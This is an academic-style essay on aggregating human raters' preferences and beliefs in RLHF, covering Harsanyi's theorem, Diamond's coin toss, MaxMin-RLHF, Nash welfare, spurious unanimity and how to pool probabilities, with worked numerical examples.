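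*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that misreporting is a general problem. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. The paper maps such methods onto voting rules. Under a classic theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. With k raters, a strategyproof training method can therefore guarantee at most 1/k of the highest achievable average reward. If a method isn't strategyproof, a single rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

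These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial solution. They estimate each rater's reward function separately and take the median weight on each feature of an answer, using cautious estimates where data are limited. The method is approximately strategyproof, and approaches the best policy as raters and data increase, provided the policy can vary each feature independently. This condition may not hold for real answers, since longer answers usually also contain more warnings.

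Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose charging raters instead. Each rater pays for the loss their report causes the others, which makes honesty always the best strategy. This works only if all raters trade money against influence on the model at the same known rate. Money then serves as the common unit, and a rich rater who cares little about the fee can outbid a poor one.

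### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences and need not measure how well off anyone is. John Weymark took up the objection in a 1991 survey of the debate. The additive form is also partly a matter of notation. We could replace each person's expected utility u with e^u, which ranks lotteries in the same order, and have the planner multiply these numbers instead of adding the original utilities. The planner's ranking would stay the same, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the planner is adding up welfare.

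In the example, Ana's utility for z is 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale because she accepts z in place of a 60% chance of x. She may be neutral about risk and get 60% as much well-being from z as from x. Or she may get only 36% as much and accept z because she is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of her well-being. If both people are cautious in this way, z gives Ben 64% of the well-being he would get from his favourite setting. Total well-being is then exactly 1 under every setting, although the sum of utilities is 1.4 for z and 1 for each of the others.

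Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Sen is right about the theorem taken alone. It supports utilitarianism only if utility rises in a straight line with well-being. That follows from what John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that a prospect is better for a person exactly when its expected well-being is higher. They admit that the hypothesis looks implausible, since it makes a double-or-nothing bet with a person's well-being just as good as keeping what they have. They defend it by arguing that if equal levels of well-being count equally whoever has them, the theorem forces everyone's utility to depend on well-being in the same way. A single attitude to risk must then be right for everybody, and risk neutrality is the least arbitrary candidate. Someone who doubts that everybody should have the same attitude to risk can reject the argument there.

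A second reply is that well-being may have no natural unit until we choose one. A box that is "twice as big" as another could have twice the height or twice the volume, and "twice as well off" may be just as vague. Broome suggests defining equal differences in well-being as equal differences in utility, and Hilary Greaves defends this as a reasonable way to settle the vagueness. But there are rival definitions, such as one from health economists, who ask how many years in one condition are worth a year in another. And if utility and well-being match by definition, the claim that a planner should add well-being loses much of its content.

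Harsanyi replied that a planner who satisfies his premises acts as if comparing people's utilities, much as a consistent bettor acts as if they had assigned probabilities to outcomes. This describes the planner's behaviour but doesn't help choose the weights.

Whichever reply succeeds, the theorem still implies that if people are cautious about their own well-being, a planner that respects their preferences must also dislike inequality in well-being. Suppose there are two people, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Giving each person five units of well-being produces a total utility of 4.47, while giving one person all ten produces 3.16, so adding utilities favours the equal split.

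### Diamond's coin toss

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection applies even if the utilities measure exactly what they should. Suppose a planner has one indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to anyone who doesn't. The planner can give the prize to Ana, or toss a coin between Ana and Ben. The expected sum of utilities is 1 either way, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a chance.

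An impartial planner considers a win for Ana as good as a win for Ben. Giving Ana the prize is the same as tossing a coin and giving it to her whichever way it lands. A fair toss differs only on tails, where Ben wins instead of Ana, which the planner considers equally good. The independence condition of expected utility theory therefore implies that the fair toss is exactly as good as giving Ana the prize. Diamond rejects that condition for the planner. He can keep the Pareto principle, which doesn't apply here because Ana prefers the certain prize and Ben prefers the toss.

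Defenders of the theorem can answer that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over, and if Ben minds the difference, his utilities should reflect it. The planner can then prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility. This reply makes the theorem harder to violate but also less informative, since we could explain away almost any violation by describing the outcomes in more detail.

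Practice doesn't clearly favour either side. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, distinguishes equal treatment ex ante, where people face the same chances, from equal treatment ex post, where the same thing happens to them. He thinks democracies usually require equal treatment ex post, since people with the same income and deductions owe the same tax. But Americans accept random tax audits, calls for jury service and the green card lottery, which treat people equally only ex ante.

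### Equality before or after the coin lands

A planner that cares about equality can use a concave function, which gives less weight to each further gain. An ex-ante egalitarian applies the function to each person's expected utility and adds the results. An ex-post egalitarian applies it to each person's utility in each possible outcome, adds the results for that outcome, and then averages the sums over outcomes. The table uses the square root and adds a third option, a compromise that is certain to give each person a utility of 0.45.

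| Option | Expected sum | Ex-ante egalitarian | Ex-post egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize to Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.9 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Only the ex-ante egalitarian agrees with Diamond that the toss beats giving Ana the prize. This planner also respects unanimity, because its score rises whenever anyone's expected utility rises and nobody's falls. But if Ana wins the toss, giving her the prize scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.41, so the planner prefers to toss again, and the same is true after every later toss. It can avoid this by remembering that Ben has already had his chance, though its preferences then depend on the past, like those of Pitis's agent that had to remember its day of play.

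The ex-post egalitarian has no such problem, because it maximises expected utility. But it chooses the compromise even though both people prefer the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. As with L and M earlier, concern about the final distribution overrides a unanimous preference.

Marc Fleurbaey has argued that the planner can be right to do this. Ana and Ben agree on the toss only because neither knows who will lose. The planner doesn't know who will lose either, but it knows that one of them will end up with 1 and the other with 0, and it considers the compromise better than either result. If it would choose the compromise after learning the result, whichever way the coin landed, it should choose it before the toss. This follows from statewise dominance, the principle that an act is better if its outcome is better in every state.

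Fleurbaey therefore restricts the Pareto principle to choices without risk and to risks that leave everyone equally well off in every state. In 2010 he showed that these conditions lead to a rule in which the planner finds, for each outcome, the utility level that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, then averages these levels over the possible outcomes. With the square-root function, a prize for one person alone is as good as 0.25 each, so the toss is worth 0.25 and the compromise 0.45.

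His argument is strongest when an AI serves many people. If a policy exposes each of a million users to an independent 1% risk of serious harm, every user may accept the risk, but the planner can be nearly certain that about 10,000 of them will suffer the harm. A critic can reply that those users had good reason to accept the risk and that the planner is overruling them even though they all agree. Fleurbaey's rule also favours shared risks. Under the rule, an even chance that both people win or both lose is worth 0.5, twice as much as the toss that is certain to give one of them the prize. The rule could therefore favour an AI system that fails everyone at once over one that fails a few people at a time.

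### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a language model for whichever group of raters it serves worst. The objective is to maximise

min over groups g of (expected reward to group g) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the usual penalty. The developer may not know which raters belong together, so the method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. During training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and adjusts the policy in that group's favour.

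The minimum applies to expected rewards, so the objective is ex ante. On the 0-to-1 scales for x, y and z, and ignoring the penalty, maximizing it means choosing x one time in six and z otherwise, which gives Ana and Ben an expected reward of two-thirds each. A planner who maximized the reward of the worse-off person in each outcome would always choose z. The expectation also averages over prompts, so good answers about cooking could offset poor answers about medicine for the same group.

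Chakraborty and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on the loss that the ordinary method, with one reward model, causes to a group whose tastes are more distinctive than the others'. The bound rises as the group becomes more distinctive or its share of the raters shrinks. In their experiments, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equally large groups with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

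They then compared trained models by how often their answers beat those of the base model, Tulu2-7B. On three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won between 55% and 60% of comparisons for the second group, while a model trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data won about 45%. For the first group, MaxMin-RLHF matched that model's win rate or exceeded it by up to 2.4 points. GPT-4 both acted as the raters and judged the answers, so the experiment shows that the method can recover simulated disagreements, which may be tidier than real ones.

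An earlier test with GPT-2 was even easier. The majority wanted positive film reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and neither group cared much about the other's criterion. A model can satisfy both groups by writing short, positive reviews, so the test shows little about what happens when helping one group hurts another.

According to *MPO* (2025), maximising the minimum amounts to maximising a weighted sum under the least favourable weights. For x, y and z, those weights count Ana twice as much as Ben. The method therefore still sets weights indirectly, through the scales on which it measures the rewards. Unlike a sum, it also requires comparing people's levels of utility. If we add 2 to all of Ben's scaled utilities, his preferences stay the same, but Ana becomes the worse-off person under every setting and the rule selects x. Raters' comparisons determine only differences in reward,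 so the developer has to decide where each group's zero lies.

### Multiplying rewards

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study several objectives for training on the feedback of known parties, which may be individuals or groups. Their main example is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards:

(V1 × V2 × ... × VM)^(1/M)

Here Vm is the expected reward to party m, so this objective is ex ante too. It rises whenever one party gains and nobody loses, and a small reward for any party lowers the whole product. The ranking it produces doesn't depend on the units of reward, because multiplying Ben's rewards by 100 multiplies every product by 100.

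The method estimates all the parties' reward functions together, on the assumption that their tastes vary along a few shared dimensions. It then scores each policy by the lowest Nash welfare consistent with the data. With high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

C × √((r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons per party, d the number of features that describe an answer, r the number of shared dimensions and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy would do. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for the average reward and for the lowest reward, so the amount of data needed gives little reason to prefer one objective to another.

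The method was tested in a simulation with 24 parties, in three clusters with different tastes, choosing among 729 policies. The minimum number of comparisons per party ranged from 150 to 3,000, and each case was run 100 times. In every case, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than the alternatives did. Methods that pooled all the parties into one reward model stayed well short of it however much data they had. The policies chosen for Nash welfare also had a higher average reward and a higher minimum reward than the pooled ones. The simulation used no language models or human raters.

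The product needs meaningful zero points, because it makes no sense with negative rewards. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep it positive, and acknowledge that the constant can change the selected policy. With the original utilities (10, 0 and 6 for Ana; 0, 1 and 0.8 for Ben), z beats x by 12.6 to 11 when the constant is 1, but x beats z by 24 to 22.4 when it is 2. As the constant grows, the product behaves more like a plain sum, and the units start to matter again. The constant cancels out of every comparison between two answers, so no amount of such feedback can determine it. Nash's bargaining solution does better because it measures gains from a fallback, but someone has to specify the fallback.

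Park and colleagues combine the rewards before taking the expectation, which makes their objective ex post. For each answer, they compute

(1/α) × log(average over people of e^(α × reward))

and train the model to maximise the expected value of the result. Setting α near 0 gives the average reward, and a large negative α gives nearly the lowest. With α at −1, Diamond's coin toss scores 0.38 and the compromise scores 0.45, so the trained model would choose the compromise against the wishes of both people. In exchange, the developer gets a single reward function that ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, no single reward function can in general reproduce the ranking that MaxMin-RLHF uses, which is why that method has to look for the worst-off group again at every step.

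## Why unanimity fails when people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem applies only when everyone accepts the same probabilities. Many of the questions that people put to an AI don't meet this condition, because users disagree about whether a headache is serious, whether a diet works or whether a law will cut crime. To cover such cases, we can replace lotteries with acts and let each person use their own probabilities. Person i then values an act f at

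the sum over all states s of pi(s) × ui(f(s))

where pi(s) is the probability that i gives to state s, and f(s) is the outcome of f in that state. The planner ranks acts in the same way, with a probability p0 and a utility u0 of its own.

When people differ in both tastes and beliefs, a planner that adds up their utilities as before and compromises between their beliefs cannot respect unanimity. To respect it, the planner must share the beliefs of everyone to whom it gives any weight, so if no two people hold the same beliefs, it can give weight to only one of them.

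### The theorem

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published a result of this kind in 1979, for rules that must be able to combine any set of preferences. As Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences*, recounts, Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the problem also arises for a single fixed group whose members satisfy Savage's axioms. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, state the theorem in a setting where an act's outcome in a given state may itself be a lottery. It has three premises:

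- Everyone, including the planner, maximises subjective expected utility.
- Tastes are diverse. For each person there are two lotteries such that this person strictly prefers one of them and everyone else is indifferent.
- The planner respects unanimity ex ante. If everyone finds one act at least as good as another, each by their own beliefs, so does the planner.

It follows that the group's utility function u0 is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights, and that the group's probabilities p0 equal the probabilities pi of every person i whose weight is positive.

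Diversity is the same condition that made Harsanyi's weights unique, so it fails when many raters choose among only a few outcomes.

If everyone holds different beliefs, a planner that meets these premises must adopt one person's beliefs and utilities as its own. Strong Pareto rules out even this dictatorship because it requires every person's weight to be positive, so no planner can satisfy all the requirements.

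### The proof

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) gives a proof in two steps. The first considers acts that give the same outcome in every state. People's beliefs about the states don't affect how they rank these acts, so Harsanyi's theorem applies, and the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

The next step uses acts that matter to only one person. Take the indivisible prize from Diamond's example, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and suppose that the planner may also give it to nobody. Ana puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.25, Ben puts it at 0.75 and the planner puts it at 0.5. The planner compares two options:

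- Ana gets the prize if tomorrow is dry, and nobody gets it if it rains.
- Ana gets the prize with probability 0.6 whatever the weather, and otherwise nobody gets it.

Ana values the bet on dry weather at 0.75 and the lottery at 0.6. Ben gets nothing either way, so he is indifferent. The planner must rank the bet at least as high as the lottery. But if Ana's weight is w, the planner values the bet at 0.5 × w and the lottery at 0.6 × w, so it can comply only if w is zero. If the planner instead adopted Ana's belief about the weather, it would undervalue a bet on rain that only Ben cares about, and Ben's weight would have to be zero.

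The same reasoning works in general. Suppose person i has a positive weight and gives some event E a higher probability than the planner does. (If i gives it a lower probability, we can use the event that E doesn't happen.) Choose a number t between the two probabilities. Diversity guarantees two lotteries, one better for person i than the other, that are equally good for everyone else. Now compare two options. The first gives the better lottery if E happens and the worse one otherwise. The second gives the better lottery with probability t and the worse one otherwise. Person i prefers the first option and everyone else is indifferent, but the planner strictly prefers the second, which violates the Pareto principle. The planner's probabilities must therefore equal i's for every event.

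Danan and colleagues show by counterexample that the planner can't solve the problem by choosing better probabilities. Suppose that Ben gets the prize if it rains and Ana gets it if it's dry. Each of them values this arrangement at 0.75 and the reverse at 0.25. A planner that gives them equal weight is indifferent whatever it believes about rain, because one of them gets the prize either way. If the favoured arrangement also reduced each person's utility by 0.01, the planner would choose the reverse against the wishes of both. Unequal weights don't help. If Ana counts twice as much as Ben, we can halve her chance of actually receiving the prize, and the planner is indifferent again.

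The conflict requires people to differ in both beliefs and tastes. When Ana and Ben had the same tastes, Ana gave a probability of 0.95 that the headache was harmless, and Ben gave 0.7. A planner who shared their tastes and gave a probability of 0.8 would have valued every act at 40% of Ana's expected utility plus 60% of Ben's, and so would have preferred any act that they both preferred.

The theorem applies to any difference in beliefs, but small differences do little harm. If the planner thinks a dry day has probability 0.74 and Ana thinks 0.75, the planner overrides her preference only when the alternative lottery offers her a chance between 0.74 and 0.75. By her own beliefs, she then loses less than 0.01.

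### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) argues that the planner should sometimes reject a unanimous preference. In its example, two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel to the death, and either can still back out.

| Outcome | First man's utility | Second man's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |
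| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A man with these utilities wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Gilboa and colleagues assume that each man is at least 85% sure he will win. If each is 90% sure, each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from the duel, more than the 0 he gets from calling it off. Both men prefer the duel, so the ex-ante Pareto principle requires the planner to prefer it too.

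But the summed utility is −4 whoever wins, so by statewise dominance a planner that weights the men equally should prefer no duel, whatever it believes about who is the better shot. Only extremely unequal weights would change this. Even a planner certain that the first man will win favours the duel only if it gives him more than five times his opponent's weight. If it shares his 90% confidence, it has to give him more than eleven times the weight.

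The men want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs about who will win, so their two disagreements cancel out and both choose to fight. If both thought the odds were even, each would have an expected utility of −2 and neither would fight. Mongin called agreement that results from disagreements cancelling out "spurious unanimity".

Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement gives society no justification for the duel, not that anyone should stop it. They compare the duel with a case Howard Raiffa described in 1968, in which all the experts on a panel prefer one option, but averaging their utilities and their probabilities separately leads to a different choice. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

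### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a poor country with old traditions that is considering a bridge to a richer, modernised neighbour. Some people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough goods and people to end it. The rest want to preserve their traditions and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't use this agreement as a reason to pay for it.

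Raters could agree in the same way. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its assistant should add a list of warning signs to every answer about headaches. Ana thinks people visit doctors too often, and she is 80% sure the list will reassure them and reduce visits. Ben thinks people don't go often enough, and he is 80% sure the list will alarm them and increase visits. Each assigns a utility of 1 to a change in the direction they want, −2 to a change in the other direction and 0 to leaving the list out. Each therefore expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 from the list, so both favor it. But their utilities will sum to −1 whether visits rise or fall.

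Ana and Ben would both pick the answer with the list. A reward model fitted to their picks would score that answer higher, just as it would score a clear answer above a garbled one, and the developer couldn't tell the two cases apart from the data. The developer could run a trial to find out how the list affects visits, but if the result were clear, either Ana or Ben would then oppose the list.

Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, any difference between their probabilities, however small, makes spurious agreement possible. Suppose Ana thinks an event has probability 0.30 and Ben thinks 0.28. We can define a larger event that occurs if either the original event does or a roulette wheel they both trust lands in a sector covering 30% of it. Ana gives the larger event a probability of 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.51, and Ben gives it 0.28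 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.496. She thinks it will probably happen, and he thinks it probably won't. Both would therefore rather have her preferred outcome if it happens and his if it doesn't than the reverse.

This shows that spurious agreement is always possible, but not that it is common. Most of the answers that raters compare are unlike an arrangement built around a roulette wheel. To measure how much spurious agreement the raters' data contain, a developer would have to ask them what they expect to happen as well as which answer they prefer.

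### Whether spurious agreement should count

Mongin claims that a planner needs reasons for its rankings, and that people's preferring something isn't in itself a reason. He also holds that the planner may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them. If people share a preference but their reasons for it conflict, the planner has no basis for siding with either set of reasons, so it doesn't have to adopt the shared preference or the opposite one.

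Someone who thinks people have a right to act on their own beliefs will say that those people's preferences do provide some reason. If two adults understand the risks of a bet and agree to it, their consent may be enough to justify it. Mongin's position leaves some room for this view, because he separates preferring an option from deciding on it. He accepts that a unanimous decision by citizens can have democratic authority even when their reasons conflict, but the Pareto principle is about what an outside observer should prefer.

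The appeal to a right is strongest when people bear the consequences of their own beliefs, but raters usually don't. When Ana and Ben choose an answer about headaches, someone else will act on it. Their right to take risks with their own health doesn't entitle them to choose a policy for strangers that each supports only because of a belief the other rejects.

The diagnosis of spurious unanimity also fits the duel better than it fits the proof of the theorem. The planner in the proof rejects Ana's bet on dry weather, which affects nobody else. Ben doesn't share her belief, but he doesn't care whether she gets the prize, so no conflict of tastes cancels out their difference in beliefs. To overrule her, the planner has to trust its own forecast over hers in a matter that concerns only her. That is much harder to defend than calling off the duel, which a planner who weights the duelists equally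 can do without any forecast. Yet granting both Ana's bet on dry weather and Ben's bet on rain produces the arrangement that gives one of them the prize in each case, which both prefer and the planner does not. Anyone who would let people make private bets but ignore spurious agreement has to explain how to tell the two apart.

Pitis considers it justifiable to combine people's utilities using a single set of probabilities, such as the AI's own. This restores the setting of Harsanyi's theorem, though the preferences the AI adds up may then differ from the ones people express. Pitis points out that when an AI is better informed than the people it serves, relying on their separate beliefs leads to worse results for them. But if the AI's forecasts are worse than theirs, it will overrule everyone because of its own mistake. The case for this solution therefore depends on how good the AI's forecasts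 are, which may vary by subject.

Mongin thinks agreement can be spurious even without uncertainty. In another version of his example, everyone knows the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the loss of tradition but regret the comfort, because they expect the poor to then demand more political influence. Sentimentalists welcome the comfort but regret the loss. Both groups support the bridge on balance, but Mongin again denies that their agreement is enough reason to build it.

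This conclusion is less convincing than the one about the duel. If the utilities measure how each person weighs the known effects, everyone gains from the bridge and the sum of their utilities rises, whereas in the duel the sum falls whatever happens. People often trade or compromise for different reasons, and we don't normally object. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) explain the difference by arguing that tastes can't be wrong, while incompatible beliefs suggest that at least one person is mistaken. On their view, agreement is suspect when it depends on conflicting beliefs, but not merely because people have different reasons for it.

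A planner could try to avoid spurious agreement by respecting unanimity only about final outcomes (ex post) and using its own probabilities. Mongin reports an objection from John Broome and others that an outcome we call final usually leaves some uncertainty, so it resembles an act. "Recovery at home", for example, doesn't settle whether the headaches will return. Ana and Ben might agree that it is a good outcome only because they have different expectations about this. The planner would then face spurious agreement about outcomes too.

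### The axioms that conflict with unanimity

Sprumont questions whether the probabilities in Savage's theory represent beliefs. They are weights that describe how a person chooses among acts, and they may reflect more than how likely the person thinks each state is. He mentions a case that Savage and Robert Aumann discussed, in which a man's wife is gravely ill. Suppose the man thinks she has a 0.8 probability of dying, and money would be worth only a quarter as much to him if she did. He is then indifferent between receiving $100 if she dies and $100 if she lives, because 0.8 × 0.25 equals 0.2 × 1. Savage's theorem assumes that money has the same value in both states, so it assigns him a probability of 0.5 that she will die.

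If differences in measured probabilities come from tastes like these, it may be that no one is mistaken, and Sprumont warns that dropping the Pareto principle would then be dangerous. He agrees that the principle is problematic when people actually disagree about how likely events are.

Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, investigated which of Savage's axioms for the planner conflict with strong Pareto. They found that two of them do, each on its own:

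- P3, or eventwise monotonicity: if one outcome is better than another, then getting the better outcome in some event, with everything else unchanged, is an improvement, unless the planner treats the event as impossible.
- P4, or weak comparative probability: which of two events the planner would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.

The weather example shows why P4 fails. If only Ana can win the prize, she would rather bet on dry weather than on rain, and Ben is indifferent, so Strong Pareto requires the planner to prefer the bet on dry weather. If only Ben can win it, the planner must prefer the bet on rain. The planner's choices imply that dry weather is more likely than rain when the prize is Ana's but less likely when it is Ben's, so no single probability can describe those choices.

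P3 fails in the same example. If the planner gives Ana and Ben equal weight, it considers a prize for one as good as a prize for the other. Under P3, it must then be indifferent to who wins if it rains, and to who wins if it stays dry. It must therefore be indifferent between the arrangement that both people prefer and its reverse, which violates strong Pareto.

A planner can keep unanimity by giving up both axioms. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* explains that such a planner can still satisfy the sure-thing principle, Savage's requirement that a comparison between two acts depend only on the states in which they differ. This leads to state-dependent expected utility, in which the value of an outcome may vary with the state. Chambers and Hayashi prove that such a planner can satisfy Pareto indifference, and according to Sprumont, the planner ranks acts by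 a weighted sum of people's own expected utilities. In the example, the planner gives Ben's interests more weight if it rains and Ana's more weight if it's dry, because Ben thought rain more likely and Ana thought dry weather more likely.

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin allows the people to have state-dependent utilities too. With no limits on how utilities vary between states, the impossibility disappears, but people's choices no longer reveal their probabilities. One way to recover these probabilities is to ask people how they would choose if the states had specified probabilities, and to work out their utilities from the answers. Mongin proves that once such a method has fixed everyone's probabilities, similar impossibility results return, though under stronger assumptions and only for some of the states.

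A developer could put the same sort of question to raters, for example by asking Ana which answer she would choose if three in ten such headaches were serious. Her reply would help separate her beliefs from her tastes, which her ordinary picks can't do. Mongin doubts that people can always make sense of choosing with probabilities they don't believe, and a rater who can't will give answers that still mix beliefs and tastes.

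## Restricting unanimity and combining beliefs

A planner that maximises expected utility can avoid the impossibility theorem by respecting unanimity less often. It then needs a rule for which agreements count, and its own probabilities for everything else. In the paper that introduced the duel, Gilboa and colleagues count only agreements that depend on undisputed probabilities. They prove that, under this condition, the planner must average people's beliefs, much as it adds up their utilities.

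### Agreement on undisputed probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues call an act a lottery if everyone gives the same probability to each event that its outcome depends on. A bet on a trusted coin is a lottery, and so is a bet on rain if Ana and Ben agree on the chance of rain. Gilboa and colleagues' restricted Pareto condition requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone else is. It doesn't apply to the duel, because the two men disagree about who will win.

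The theorem assumes that everyone, including the planner, maximises subjective expected utility, and that any event can be divided into less probable ones. The restricted condition then holds if and only if there are fixed weights such that

u0 = w1·u1 + ... + wn·un + c

p0 = v1·p1 + ... + vn·pn, where v1 + ... + vn = 1

The first formula is Harsanyi's, since acts with agreed probabilities work just like his lotteries. The second is more surprising because the condition covers only undisputed events yet also restricts the planner's probabilities for disputed ones.

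Suppose everyone gives an event, such as a coin landing heads, a probability of one half, and the planner prefers outcome A to outcome B. Everyone is indifferent between getting A on heads and B on tails, and getting B on heads and A on tails. The planner must therefore be indifferent too. Since it prefers A to B, it must also give heads a probability of one half.

Now suppose that Ana gives rain a probability of 0.25 and Ben gives it 0.75, while Ana gives a late train 0.75 and Ben gives it 0.25. They disagree about both events, but they each give a probability of 0.5 to the event that either the coin lands heads and it rains, or the coin lands tails and the train is late. The planner must then also give this event 0.5, so the planner's probabilities for rain and for a late train must add up to 1. Combinations like this make the planner's probability for any event depend only on the people's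 probabilities for it. The argument about straight lines and planes in Harsanyi's proof then shows that the planner's probability is a weighted average of theirs.

The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on tastes. A developer could count a doctor's beliefs ten times as heavily as Ana's while giving their tastes equal weight. However, the same belief weights apply to every event, so a planner that trusts the doctor more than Ana about headaches must also trust the doctor more about trains.

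The condition also allows negative weights, which would count a person's beliefs or tastes against them. Gilboa and colleagues note that stronger conditions can exclude this. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, limit unanimity differently, by testing it against beliefs that society could consider reasonable. Their condition is equivalent to combining tastes and beliefs separately, with no negative weights in either.

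This approach still leaves some seemingly harmless agreements unprotected. For example, the restricted condition does not protect Ana's private bet on dry weather, because Ben disagrees with her about how likely dry weather is.

Gilboa and colleagues had a political reason for wanting a positive result. They argue that if nobody could combine everyone's preferences, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the minority. A developer that fits its model to the majority of raters could make the same excuse.

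### Agreement by coincidence

Two people may agree on a probability only because neither knows what the other has learned. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) gives an abstract example, adapted here to the headache. Suppose the cause is dehydration, eye strain or a sinus infection. Ana has learned that it isn't eye strain, and Ben has learned that it isn't dehydration. Each assigns a probability of 0.25 to the infection and 0.75 to the other cause they haven't ruled out.

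They must choose between a painkiller, which works unless the cause is an infection, and an antibiotic, which works only if the cause is an infection. Each gives the infection a probability of 0.25, so both prefer the painkiller. Any weighted average of their beliefs also gives the infection 0.25, so the planner chooses the painkiller too. But their combined information rules out every cause except the infection, so only the antibiotic will work.

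Pivato and Tchouante, following Mongin and Pivato, call this complementary ignorance. They add that a planner who knows people's probabilities well enough to apply the restricted condition also knows what each person has ruled out, and so could have combined that information.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, describes a related problem in which people reach the same belief for conflicting reasons. For example, everyone in a group might believe that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. Some believe it because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong.

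Dietrich therefore restricts unanimity further, to cases where people agree on the probability of every event. Real groups almost never agree this much, so this condition alone would barely constrain the planner. Dietrich gets a specific rule by adding a requirement about how the planner learns.

### Linear and geometric averages

Linear averaging adds people's probabilities, multiplied by their weights. Geometric averaging multiplies the probabilities instead, with the weights as powers. For each state s,

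p0(s) is proportional to p1(s)^v1 × p2(s)^v2 × ... × pn(s)^vn

and the planner rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Ana thinks a diet works with probability 0.8, and Ben thinks it works with probability 0.2. A trial then produces a favourable report, which has a probability of 0.9 if the diet works and 0.1 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds that the diet works by nine. Ana's odds rise from 4 to 36, which is a probability of about 0.97. Ben's rise from 0.25 to 2.25, or about 0.69. With equal weights, the planner's probability depends on the method and on the order of the steps:

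| Order | Linear average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Combine beliefs, then update | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Update beliefs, then combine | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Averaging people's beliefs geometrically and then updating on evidence with Bayes' rule gives the same result as updating first, because both steps multiply probabilities. With a linear average, which adds probabilities, the order matters.

A planner that takes a new linear average after every report can lose money for certain. Before the trial, it gives the diet a 0.90 chance of working if the report is favourable, so it will agree to pay $0.88 in that case for a ticket worth $1 if the diet works. Once the favourable report arrives, its new average is 0.83, and it will sell the ticket for $0.85, losing three cents. For an unfavourable report, the probability is 0.10 before the trial and 0.17 after the report arrives. The planner will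 agree in advance to sell the ticket for $0.12 in that case and later buy it back for $0.15, again losing three cents.

The same inconsistency can disrupt the planner's plans. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the planner learns that one man does not have the better weapon. Updating its earlier linear average of the men's beliefs by Bayes' rule would give the duel an expected utility of 0.08, so it should favour fighting. But it averages the men's updated beliefs instead, which gives −0.19, so it opposes the fight.

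Geometric averaging also avoids the mistake about the sinus infection. Ana gives eye strain a probability of zero and Ben gives dehydration zero, so the average gives both a probability of zero and only the infection remains. But anyone with a nonzero weight, however small, can then veto a state by giving it a probability of zero, even if they are wrong.

It also handles separate pieces of uncertain evidence badly. If Ana and Ben had each seen a different favourable trial, the two independent reports together should multiply the planner's odds by 81. Equal geometric weights multiply them by only nine, as if both had read the same report.

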